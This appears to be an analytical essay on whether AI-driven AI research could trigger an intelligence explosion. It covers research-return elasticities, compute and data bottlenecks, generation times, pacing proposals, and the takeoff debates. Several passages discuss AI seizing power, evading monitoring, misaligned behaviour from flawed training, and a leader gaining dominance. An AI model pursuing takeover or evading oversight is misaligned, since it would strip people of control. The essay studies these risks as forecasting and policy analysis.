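They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In Epoch AI's data, multiplying training compute by 2.72 raises a model's score by about 6.5 points. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, gaining one point requires algorithms that are about 15% more efficient, since 1 divided by 6.5 is 0.15. With a return to research of 1, keeping up the pace after that improvement takes about 15% more research effort. Progress therefore accelerates itself only if one extra ECI point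 raises research productivity by more than 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher. They assume that AI hardly helped researchers at the start of this period and made them four times as productive by the end, as Anthropic's staff reported in the company's survey. Each point therefore raised productivity by about 9%, since 1.09^16 is about 4. The product of the elasticities is then about 0.56, a little over half of what a self-sustaining acceleration would need.

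An average of 9% is probably too high. The fourfold gain is the staff's own estimate, and they were rating Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8. A 1.8-fold to threefold gain fits the other evidence from Anthropic better, and would mean that each point added 4% to 7%. These figures also cover only the work people do. Research depends on compute too, so total research effort rose by less.

One point may now add much more to productivity than the average suggests, and much more than it did in early 2025, because a more capable model can take over whole projects instead of isolated tasks. Cunningham and colleagues make the same argument, noting that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In Anthropic's surveys, the median answer doubled between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which suggests the rise could be steep. At 15% a point,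 productivity doubles in about five points. If Mythos Preview is less than five points ahead of Opus 4.6, those answers would put the latest gains above the threshold, although they are too unreliable to settle the matter.

The threshold may also be changing. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort could therefore be growing much faster than threefold a year. If algorithmic progress hasn't sped up to match, the return to research is below 1 and the threshold is higher than 15%.

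On the other hand, the calibration leaves out some feedback that would speed up progress. Better software also makes AI cheaper to run, so a company can use more of it for research on the same chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, this could make progress accelerate itself even if the main loop is too weak to do so alone. So far it seems to add little, judging by METR's experiment with the NanoGPT speedrun, in which AI agents found few further improvements after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Revenue from AI can also pay for more chips, but that feedback runs through the wider economy and is slower.

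The ECI may not be the best measure of capability for this purpose either. It combines tests of many abilities, while the feedback loop depends only on those that improve AI. Algorithmic progress could therefore start to accelerate as AI gets better at coding and optimisation, where computers can check the results, even if AI improves much more slowly at other work.

Two of the economists work at METR, and in a METR note they call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They think the most uncertain link in the loop is how strongly more capable AI would speed up algorithmic progress, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

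### Why the two results are compatible

Chan and colleagues find that AI progress could accelerate itself, while Cunningham and colleagues find that the feedback is too weak. The results are compatible because they concern different stages of automation. When AI does all the research, doubling algorithmic efficiency is assumed to double research labour, so the last two elasticities in the product multiply to 1 and the condition becomes r > 1. Today they multiply to about 0.56, even if the fourfold survey answer is correct, because much of the research still depends on people and other inputs that don't grow when algorithms improve.

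Cunningham and colleagues assume that r, the return to research, is exactly 1, while Chan and colleagues use 1.39. If r is 1, even full automation would produce only steady exponential growth, without the tenfold speed-up in Chan and colleagues' example. The data are too uncertain to choose between the two values.

The choice of r makes less difference to whether AI progress is already accelerating itself. With an r of 1.39, the threshold falls from 15% to about 11% per ECI point, still above the estimated 9%. With 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, it falls to about 8%. AI progress would then already be accelerating itself, but only if the survey answers from Anthropic's staff are also right.

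## What could slow or stop a self-sustaining acceleration?

Better software can give a company more AI researchers but not more chips, so a shortage of computing power for experiments is the most serious natural limit on an acceleration, though the evidence for it is mixed. The time needed to train and test each new model rules out infinite growth, but not progress much faster than today's. Governments and companies could also slow development on purpose.

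### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If AI took over the research while the number of chips stayed the same, millions of AI systems would share the chips that a few thousand people now use for experiments. These systems would also need chips to run on, which would leave fewer for experiments.

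How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers and companies respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2. The usual formula for research effort R is

R = [a·L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)·C^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where L is labour, C is compute for experiments and a is the weight on labour. When σ is 1, the formula becomes L^a · C^(1−a), the form that Greenblatt's rule for converting labour into progress takes. The table shows how much research effort rises if a is 0.5 and compute stays the same.

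| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

If compute is fixed and σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is below 1, extra labour can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. An acceleration that depends on extra labour must fade as research effort nears that ceiling. A ceiling of 16 times current effort would still allow a dramatic speed-up first, but a ceiling of 2 times would allow almost none. Fixed compute makes acceleration harder even if σ is 1. If the exponent on labour, a, is 0.5, doubling labour raises research effort only 1.41-fold, so progress would accelerate only if the return to total research effort were above 2, instead of above 1.

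In 2025, two of Cunningham's co-authors, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tried to estimate σ from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. Their answer depends on how large an experiment has to be to be useful. Suppose a company's research compute and its largest training run both grow tenfold. The company can run ten times as many experiments if small ones are good enough, but no more than before if useful experiments have to be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest training run. In the first case, labour can largely replace compute, while in the second, as Chan and colleagues report, the limited data suggest that software alone couldn't produce an intelligence explosion.

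It isn't clear which assumption is right. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in much larger models. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and Chan and colleagues think more research could improve these extrapolations. Large numbers of AI systems could do that research.

The recent doubling of Anthropic's pace is some evidence against the most pessimistic view, that extra labour can't help unless compute grows faster. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes from the doubling that it clearly can. He finds it more plausible that compute caps the speed-up at several times today's pace, but a doubling is too small to test that. METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

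### Dependence on larger training runs

If most AI progress comes from methods that help mainly in large models, as the transformer does, progress could slow once training runs stop growing, even with plenty of researchers and experiments.

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Cunningham and colleagues, argue that pretraining algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Efficiency doubles every nine months at the higher rate and every 20 or 21 months at the lower one. If training runs stopped growing and progress fell all the way to the lower rate, the same research would produce only 44% as many doublings. Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate of r would then fall from 1.9 to about 0.8, and progress would slow down after full automation instead of accelerating.

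That calculation is probably too pessimistic. A company whose training runs had stopped growing could still look for methods that work well at the very large size they had reached. Progress on small models has also been fast by another measure. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by today's standards, 700-fold by 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, as fast as Gundlach's rate for the largest models. However, people may have found many of these methods while working on larger models, so the GPT-2 figure doesn't show how fast progress would be if nobody were scaling up.

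Davidson points out that Anthropic's speed-up doesn't settle this question either. Training compute was still growing, so any methods that depend on scale could still contribute.

### Data and tasks that resist automation

Text from the internet is another input that adding AI researchers can't easily increase. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that, after 2028, the supply will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to produce useful training examples for AI systems that outperform them.

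Reinforcement learning already partly solves the shortage of training data in maths and coding. It also suits AI research, since an agent can change a training program, run it and measure the result. In biology, checking a result may take a slow and expensive laboratory experiment. A shortage of data might therefore do little to stop AI from improving AI, but greatly limit what else the improved AI can do.

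Tasks that only people can do could slow AI research. If people still have to do 5% of the work, Amdahl's law limits a company to 20 times as much research, however many AI researchers it has. Each doubling of that limit requires halving the human share, so automation must keep advancing for the acceleration to continue.

A growth model by Davidson and several co-authors suggests that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could cause an intelligence explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate. But Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they will hold back progress. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days. Tasks like these have clear answers, so AI will probably learn them before it learns to choose a good research direction.

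### How much research can happen at once?

Some experiments have to run one after another, because the result of each determines what the next one should be. If a discovery takes 20 such experiments and each runs for three days, the discovery takes at least 60 days, however many researchers there are. The standard growth equation does not include this minimum time.

AI can still shorten the gaps between experiments. If an experiment takes three days and people need another nine to analyse the result and prepare the next test, each cycle takes 12 days. AI that did the analysis and preparation instantly would cut the cycle to three days, making a series of experiments four times as fast. Any further gain would have to come from shorter experiments.

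More compute can also reduce the waiting, but the amount needed rises steeply with each step a company prepares for. If each experiment has ten plausible outcomes, a company can save three days by running all ten possible follow-ups in advance. Preparing for every outcome three steps ahead takes 1,000 experiments at the third step alone. Having to run experiments in order is therefore a bigger problem if compute for experiments is also scarce. It matters much less if researchers can pursue many independent ideas, but nobody seems to have measured how much of AI research allows this.

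### Temporary spurts and narrow gains

AI will probably be much better at improving some parts of model training than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls. One reason progress would stall is that some components are already close to their limits. If a kernel, the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip, is 50% efficient, its efficiency can at most double.

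Amdahl's law could also slow the acceleration, and it applies to compute as well as to researchers' time. If AI can improve only one of two necessary parts of training that each use half the compute, making that part ten times as efficient makes training as a whole 1.8 times as efficient. Another tenfold improvement brings the total only to 1.98.

Such a spurt could still be important. Algorithmic efficiency has recently grown about threefold a year, which means it doubles in around seven and a half months. AI might double it in weeks, and an observer who saw only those weeks could easily mistake them for the start of an intelligence explosion. Spurts are most likely where improvements are easy to check, such as in making a finished model run faster. Better neural network designs may offer much larger gains, but they are harder to check.

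The acceleration could also be limited to some capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues separate the *narrow capabilities* that help AI improve algorithms from the *broad capabilities* that matter to the rest of the economy. Broad capabilities also accelerate if each doubling of algorithmic efficiency improves them by the same amount, but those gains might shrink. For example, if each doubling takes 24% less time than the last but adds 30% fewer points to a broad test score, the score rises at a slowing rate even though algorithmic progress is accelerating.

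An acceleration could stay narrow if AI became superhuman at optimising code while still lacking the data to learn medicine or management. But maths and most programming are as easy to check as algorithm research, so a narrow acceleration would probably include them and would have some economic value. Skills learned in these fields might eventually carry over to work that is harder to check.

### The time each round takes

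The growth equations treat improvement as continuous, but AI companies improve models in rounds. They design a model, train it, test it and then use it to help build the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the *generation time* and shows that it determines whether growth can reach infinity at a finite date.

Let T₁ be the time the first round takes, T₂ the time for the second, and so on. Ord's theorem gives two conditions for infinite growth in finite time, and both must hold:

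- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
- The improvements in ability from each round add up without limit.

Each round adds a finite amount of ability, so ability can become infinite in a finite time only if infinitely many rounds fit into that time.

Solomonoff's example, in which chip speed becomes infinite after four years, meets both conditions. Suppose that no round can take less than three months. The first five doublings then take 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 years, so after four years chips are only 32 times as fast as at the start. From then on their speed grows exponentially, 16-fold a year.

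Each round can be shorter than the last without infinitely many rounds fitting into a finite time. If the first takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, even though more than 12,000 rounds fit into the first ten years.

Growth can be faster than exponential even when every round of improvement takes the same time, as long as each round brings a larger percentage improvement than the last. Suppose ability starts at 1 and each three-month round adds the square of current ability. Ability then rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 within a year. The continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A² with time measured in rounds, reaches infinity after three months. Treating improvement as continuous can therefore make an explosion look much more extreme than it would be.

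But we can't tell from the theorem which process is faster in practice. In one of Ord's examples, round n takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to ability. Ability does reach infinity, but if the first round takes a year, getting there takes about a century. A process that never reaches infinity could transform the world long before then.

#### Can training runs get short enough?

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some rounds of improvement take only seconds, such as when an AI rewrites the software that lets a model use tools. But that is only a small part of AI development, and the gains would probably run out quickly if the model itself stayed the same. Improving pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

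Training runs can currently last three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. In their calculation of a tenfold speed-up within 17 months, the last doubling of software quality takes only about two weeks. Both can be true if one new model brings several doublings at once, but to keep up ten times the starting pace with three-month training runs, each model would have to be about 100 times as efficient as the one before.

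Companies could avoid some of the delay by improving the same model repeatedly after pretraining. More efficient methods can also shorten training runs, but the more of an efficiency gain a developer uses to finish the next model sooner, the less is left to make that model better.

Ord considers it plausible that an explosion would have distinct phases. Progress would first accelerate as AI replaced slow human work and each generation of AI took less time to develop. Once generation times couldn't get any shorter, growth would become exponential at a much higher rate than today. Progress would then level off as AI approached some ceiling. That ceiling might come from silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data, and it might be far below the limits of intelligence itself. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining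 and reinforcement learning.

### Slowing down on purpose

A government could also impose a minimum time between generations of models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

In Ord's framework, the wait adds a fixed amount of time to every round, which makes infinite growth in finite time impossible for as long as the rule holds. It also slows a fast process much more than a slow one. A 90-day wait makes a six-month round 1.5 times as long, a one-month round four times as long and a one-week round 14 times as long. In Solomonoff's example, the first ten doublings take just under four years, and nine 90-day waits between them add 2.2 years. A hundred doublings would also fit into four years without the waits, but take 28 years with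 them.

Progress could be faster than today's even with the wait. If all other work took no time, a company could complete at most about four rounds a year with a 90-day wait and six with a 60-day wait. If each round doubled efficiency, efficiency would grow roughly 17-fold or 68-fold a year, compared with about threefold recently. Growth could still be faster than exponential if each round brought a larger improvement than the last.

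A wait might also slow progress less than this arithmetic suggests, because people and older models could keep doing research in the meantime. A company might also avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none large enough to count as a "much stronger" model, unless the rule added them up. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that delaying deployment builds up unused capability, which companies could put to use all at once if the rule ended.

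#### Limits on pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes limiting how good models can get, rather than how soon companies can use them. He argues for pretraining loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Companies would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and wouldn't cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. The length of the pause would therefore depend on progress in safety research. A limit on loss also covers gains from better algorithms, which a cap on training compute would miss. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes prefers loss to compute for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

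Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea but described three drawbacks. Loss misses what models learn in reinforcement learning, so a limit would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Companies could also make the loss worse without making the model weaker. A limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

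Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example of cheating, in which a company could train a very capable model never to use the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its measured loss would be infinite. Auditors would catch that, but subtler changes to the training data or to how the model splits up text might be hard to tell from legitimate design choices.

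A more serious problem is that research would continue below the limit. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone, in which case a limit on loss wouldn't stop the feedback loop. Anthropic also pointed out that companies could spend the pause finding better training methods (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). If algorithms kept improving threefold a year during a two-year pause, a company could train with methods nine times better as soon as the pause ended. The sudden jump would undo some of the delay.

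Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because even a temporary delay gives people more time to prepare and the limits could rise gradually instead of disappearing all at once. They would support it much more strongly if it also restricted research on better pretraining algorithms.

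## How long would it take to go from human-level AI to superintelligence?

Forecasters who have modelled this step mostly expect it to take between a few months and a few years, unless people deliberately slow it down. Davidson's best guess in 2023 was less than a year. Lifland of the AI Futures Project gives a 60% chance that superintelligence arrives within three years of coding being fully automated, a milestone that probably comes before human-level AI. Nobody can test these figures yet, so much of the debate is about whether slightly weaker AI will transform the world in the years just before this step, or whether AI will go from minor importance to dominance in one jump.

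### The dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano

In a 2018 essay, Christiano argued that the transition to superintelligence would be gradual. He reasoned that a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, so before anyone builds a very powerful AI, someone will build a slightly less powerful one. That AI would affect economic growth and military strength almost as much. The world should therefore already be changing very fast by the time superintelligence arrives.

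Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, a four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling, requires growth of 19% a year, about six times the recent rate. The four-to-one ratio has some basis in history. According to the research group AI Impacts, the last time world output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long was between 4000 and 3000 BC. Even the Industrial Revolution was not an exception, so a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would break a pattern that has held for 5,000 years.

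Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay in writing. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near 5% a year until a superintelligent AI suddenly killed everyone. He agreed that weaker systems would come first, but expected their effects to be much smaller. He compared them to the first nuclear reactor, which could almost sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did, but was of little use until then. He also expected regulation to hold weaker AI back. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the delay in vaccination was bureaucratic, so an AI that designed one in an hour would hardly speed it up.

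### Evolution, insights and past inventions

The best-known argument for a jump comes from human evolution. Human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and relatively few genetic changes separate the two species, yet only humans build nuclear reactors. Christiano replied that evolution selected chimps for survival and reproduction, not usefulness, so an ability such as doing science could appear abruptly as a side effect. AI developers aim at usefulness directly, so it should rise more smoothly.

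Yudkowsky thought this dismissed the evidence too quickly. He argued that a small evolutionary change turned a brain suited to a few tasks into one that can master almost any field, so AI developers could come across such a change too. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises Christiano's reply, but still finds only a small reason to expect a very fast takeoff.

Experience with language models favours Christiano on this point. Models that are still worse than people at many tasks write most of Anthropic's code and bring in large revenues. If AI had followed the path from chimps to humans, it would have been nearly useless for work until a small change made it brilliant. This experience is weaker evidence about AI that works differently from today's models.

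A jump could also come from one missing insight. Yudkowsky described current methods as learning huge numbers of shallow patterns, and suspected that intelligence has a deeper core that generalises much more widely. Whoever found it might get from mediocre to superhuman AI with little further work. He cited AlphaGo as one example, because it added little to earlier AI technology but broke the trend in computer Go. Christiano saw no reason why general intelligence should depend on such an insight. The reasoning models of 2024 are the closest thing to a test so far, and their one-off jump in scores fell far short of a leap from mediocre to superhuman.

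AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looks at how often other technologies have jumped ahead of their past trend. It measures each jump by how many years early the progress came. For example, a record might stand at 600 units and have been rising by two units a year. An invention that raises it to 800 five years later delivers 100 years of progress in five, so it is 95 years early.

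*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines 38 trends and finds a clear jump of more than a century's progress in 12 of them. It counts ten events that caused such jumps. The first transatlantic telegraph cable put message speed 2,085 years ahead of its trend, and nuclear weapons put the energy released per kilogram of explosive about 7,000 years ahead.

These figures overstate how common jumps are, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain them. Neither of the two AI trends had a jump of even ten years. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in image recognition when AlexNet, the neural network that started the deep learning boom, won a major contest in 2012. Only two years of earlier data were available for the image recognition trend.

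A jump in a technology also doesn't have to cause a jump in its effects. Penicillin did not suddenly reduce American syphilis deaths by more than ten years' worth of progress at the earlier rate, and nuclear weapons did not clearly make explosive power cheaper. Given the historical record, gradual progress is the better default assumption, but a jump in some important ability would not be very surprising.

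### Could AI become decisive before growth rises?

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo objects to measuring takeoff by economic growth. He cares more about the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and he thinks this could easily come years before growth picks up. AI has to be cheap enough to replace large numbers of workers before it can transform the economy, and firms have to design and test products and build factories. But a single very capable system might be enough to gain political power, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run.

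Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world economic growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. He concedes that the analogy is far from perfect and that the point of no return could also come after growth accelerates.

Kokotajlo would instead call a takeoff slower the more it gives people a chance to respond. In a slower takeoff, small AI failures would provide warnings, many people would worry about the risks, several projects would share the lead, the leading systems would differ from one another, and the world would already look strange. He admits that these conditions are harder to measure than growth. But his objection to relying on growth is sound, because AI could already be dangerous while the economy is still growing 3% a year, as it would be until the end in Yudkowsky's scenario.

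Christiano's test can also mislead about AI progress itself. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that AI may have little effect on total output until shortly before it takes over the economy. For example, suppose AI produces 1% of world output and the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year. If AI's output triples every year, world output doubles over four years before the first one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff counts as slow. If AI's output grows fivefold every year, world output rises by only about half in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff counts as fast. AI's output grows at a constant rate in both cases, so the fast takeoff doesn't reflect a jump in AI progress.

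### Davidson's model of a continuous takeoff

Progress can be continuous and still very fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher than the next but the slope is very steep.

In Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy, AI's abilities rise smoothly with effective compute, so the length of takeoff depends on how fast developers cross the gap between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. He estimated that crossing this gap would take 10,000 times more effective compute, but he was very uncertain and considered anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible.

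The comparison with chimps suggests a small gap. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson estimates that tripling the size of a language model and increasing its training data in proportion takes about ten times the compute. Human brains are about three times the size of chimp brains, so if a chimp-sized brain couldn't do 20% of human tasks even with the right training, the gap might be only tenfold.

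On the other hand, AI may be much better at some tasks than others. People may have automated over 80% of the cognitive work done in 1700, most of it in farming, with machines that were far from able to do the rest. AI in 2026 fits this pattern better than it fits the chimp comparison, since it solves extremely hard maths problems but designs poor AI evaluations. This suggests a larger gap and a longer takeoff.

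The speed depends on three growth rates, which add up when expressed as logarithms:

growth in effective compute = growth in software quality + growth in compute per dollar + growth in spending on the largest training run

Davidson first calculated how long a 10,000-fold gain in effective compute would take with no help from AI. Effective compute would grow about fivefold a year at first, then slow to about 2.5-fold a year, because the largest training run would already use much of the world's supply of AI chips and that share couldn't keep rising. At the average rate, the gain would take eight years. Including more of the obstacles to expanding research raised the estimate to 12 years, and including AI's help with software, chips and the wider economy cut it to five.

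He then ran the model many times with different inputs. If human-level AI is easy to train, the gap can't be very large, and accounting for this reduced the median to about four years. Accounting for AI research being easier to automate than other work reduced it to about three.

In 10% of these runs, takeoff took less than ten months, and in another 10% it took more than 12.5 years. Davidson's own forecast had the same median but a wider range, with a 10% chance of more than 20 years. He widened it because the model leaves out both sudden breakthroughs and delays in training and using new AI systems.

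Takeoff is also faster if human-level AI is easier to build. Davidson's median estimate was that training it with 2020 methods would take 10³⁶ FLOP. If his median had been 10³¹, he would have raised the chance of a takeoff in under a year from 25% to 40%, and in under three years from 50% to 70%. One reason is that the largest training run would still be using a small share of the world's chips when takeoff began, so a developer could scale up training quickly by using more of them.

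#### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Davidson's estimate that this last step would take less than a year relies on a simpler argument. Human-level AI would increase the effort going into AI software more than tenfold, when software efficiency was already doubling about once a year. If ten times the effort made progress ten times as fast, efficiency would double ten times in a year, an increase of about 1,000 times.

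But if duplicated work meant that ten times the effort made progress only about three times as fast, the gain in a year would be roughly ninefold. The estimate therefore holds only if effort increases far more than tenfold, which is quite possible with millions of AI researchers, or if superintelligence is only slightly harder to build than human-level AI.

#### Later criticism

Effective compute has grown about 10.7-fold a year since 2020, faster than the model assumed. At that rate, a 10,000-fold gain takes just under four years, half as long as in Davidson's first calculation.

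More fundamentally, the model treats every advance as a way to save compute. It doesn't separately model data or training environments, which matter a great deal for reinforcement learning, and it can't represent a new method that does something 2020 methods couldn't do with any amount of compute. Davidson listed both limitations himself. The model also can't predict when AI will be able to deceive people or seize power, which Kokotajlo thinks matters most.

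### Feedback through software, chip design and chip production

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops in which AI helps create better AI. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and other parts of AI development that don't require new hardware. In the chip design loop, AI improves chips by doing the kind of research done at companies such as Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and chips.

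They expect AI to automate software research first, because it happens entirely on computers and AI companies already have the data. Chip design depends more on physical experiments and on specialists who pass on their knowledge in person. Automating chip production would also require capable robots, and robotics has advanced relatively slowly.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates, counting earlier loops | Further growth in effective compute before physical limits |
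|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a model | 50% | 10 trillion-fold |
| Chip design | Many months to produce enough new chips | 75% | 1 million-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 90% | 100,000-fold |

The chances apply only if AI has fully automated each loop and regulation or conflict doesn't interfere. The chance for software is about 50% because estimates of r, the returns to research effort, lie on both sides of 1. The chance for chip production is higher because twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many new robots and factories, and any improvement in robot design raises that output further.

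An explosion could therefore still happen if software feedback died out, but it would be slower. Davidson and colleagues estimate that manufacturers would need about a year to make as many AI chips as already exist, even if AI designed a better chip overnight. People would have more time to respond, and the feedback would depend on physical supply chains, not only on an AI company's computers.

#### How big would a software explosion be?

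Davidson and Houlden simulated the software loop in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). The simulation starts when AI can do all AI research, and it draws three inputs from ranges: software initially improves 2 to 32 times as fast as in recent years, r is between 0.4 and 3.6, and software can advance by the equivalent of 6 to 16 years of recent AI progress before it reaches its limits. They estimated about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

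Those years refer to total progress, which normally comes from both more computing power and better software. Three years of total progress increases effective compute about a thousandfold. Software has recently improved about threefold a year, so at that rate software alone would take more than six years to produce the same gain. To produce it in one year, software would have to improve more than six times as fast. If a shortage of compute for experiments limited the speed-up to five times, which is consistent with what Davidson now finds plausible, software alone could not compress three years of progress into one.

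The simulation may also understate the chance of a very large explosion. Davidson estimated the limits of software by asking people how far its efficiency could exceed the human brain's, then having others review the results. Readers objected that his range was much too narrow. He agreed that the uncertainty was far greater than in the simulation, and that a wider range would give more weight to dramatic outcomes.

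Nobody knows how large a gain in effective compute would turn human-level AI into superintelligence. Davidson and colleagues equate a thousandfold gain with the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Reaching superintelligence might take one more gain of that size or several.

### Which predictions have held up so far?

Christiano was right that weaker AI would be valuable and attract enormous investment long before superintelligence. AI also began to speed up AI research while people still did much of the work, as he expected. Nothing has happened that resembles the most extreme version of a jump, in which one system improves itself within days or months before anyone has built anything comparable.

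It isn't clear that Yudkowsky ever predicted this extreme version. In the discussion of *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026*, one commenter remembers it as the main scenario in earlier writing by Yudkowsky and his colleagues, while another cites a 2008 paper in which he says he is undecided about takeoff speed. His forecast that growth would stay on trend until a sudden end fits the data so far, but so does almost every other view. The fact that no jump has happened yet is only weak evidence against him, because he expected it to come later.

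Yudkowsky won his clearest bet with Christiano. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. In 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced a model that solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Christiano had written in advance that losing might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%.

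The result is weak evidence about whether AI progress comes in jumps, though. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was far harder. Christiano had also warned that the bet would be a poor test of whether progress is continuous, since there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. The result mainly showed that he had underestimated AI's progress in maths.

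Davidson's model has been fairly accurate about how much AI speeds up AI research. He expected a speedup of about 1.3 to 1.8 times by the time AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in the wider economy. The estimates for Anthropic in autumn 2026 range from 1.3 to 2 times. By that measure, his takeoff may already have begun, and it would end around 2029 if it took three years, his median estimate.

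The economic evidence suggests an earlier stage. Davidson calculated that AI able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output if firms used it wherever it was profitable. OpenAI and Anthropic together were on course for annualised revenue of little more than $200 billion at the end of 2026. Revenue understates AI's value to its users, and slow adoption explains some of the difference, but a fiftyfold gap makes it doubtful that AI has reached the 20% mark outside software.

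Forethought's simulation is harder to check, because AI doesn't yet do all AI research. But the bottom of its range for the initial speed-up, a factor of two, now looks too low. AI may already provide close to a twofold speed-up at Anthropic, even though people still direct most of the work.

Early dates for superintelligence are hard to reconcile with a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense, which requires world output to double over four years before it first doubles in one. If the first one-year doubling began in January 2030, the last four-year period that could qualify began in January 2026, and growth is nowhere near the required 19% a year. Christiano seems to have moved toward expecting a fast takeoff. Around 2021 he gave it about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In 2026, a commenter who had just spoken to him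 reported that he thought a slow takeoff only 40% likely.

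## Could one project's lead grow until it dominates?

If AI progress accelerates, a lead of a few months could become a very large gap in ability. The leader could then dominate only if rivals were slow to copy its work and governments didn't stop it. Dominance seems more plausible for a country or a group of allies than for a single company, but even a country would have to work hard to keep its technology from spreading.

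### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about this in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky expected one AI system to improve itself extremely fast, a process he called "foom", and leave everyone else behind, while Hanson expected growth to speed up across the whole economy. A 2013 ebook, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collects their posts.

Yudkowsky pointed out that until now, the process that makes improvements has hardly ever improved itself. Evolution produced better animals that rarely changed how evolution works, and people invented better technology with the same brains. An AI that could redesign itself would also get better at making improvements. In *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he argued that its progress would either die out or explode, because only an unlikely balance of diminishing returns would keep it at a pace people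 could follow.

This is too strong. If r, the returns to research effort, is only slightly above 1, progress accelerates but can take many years to become much faster.

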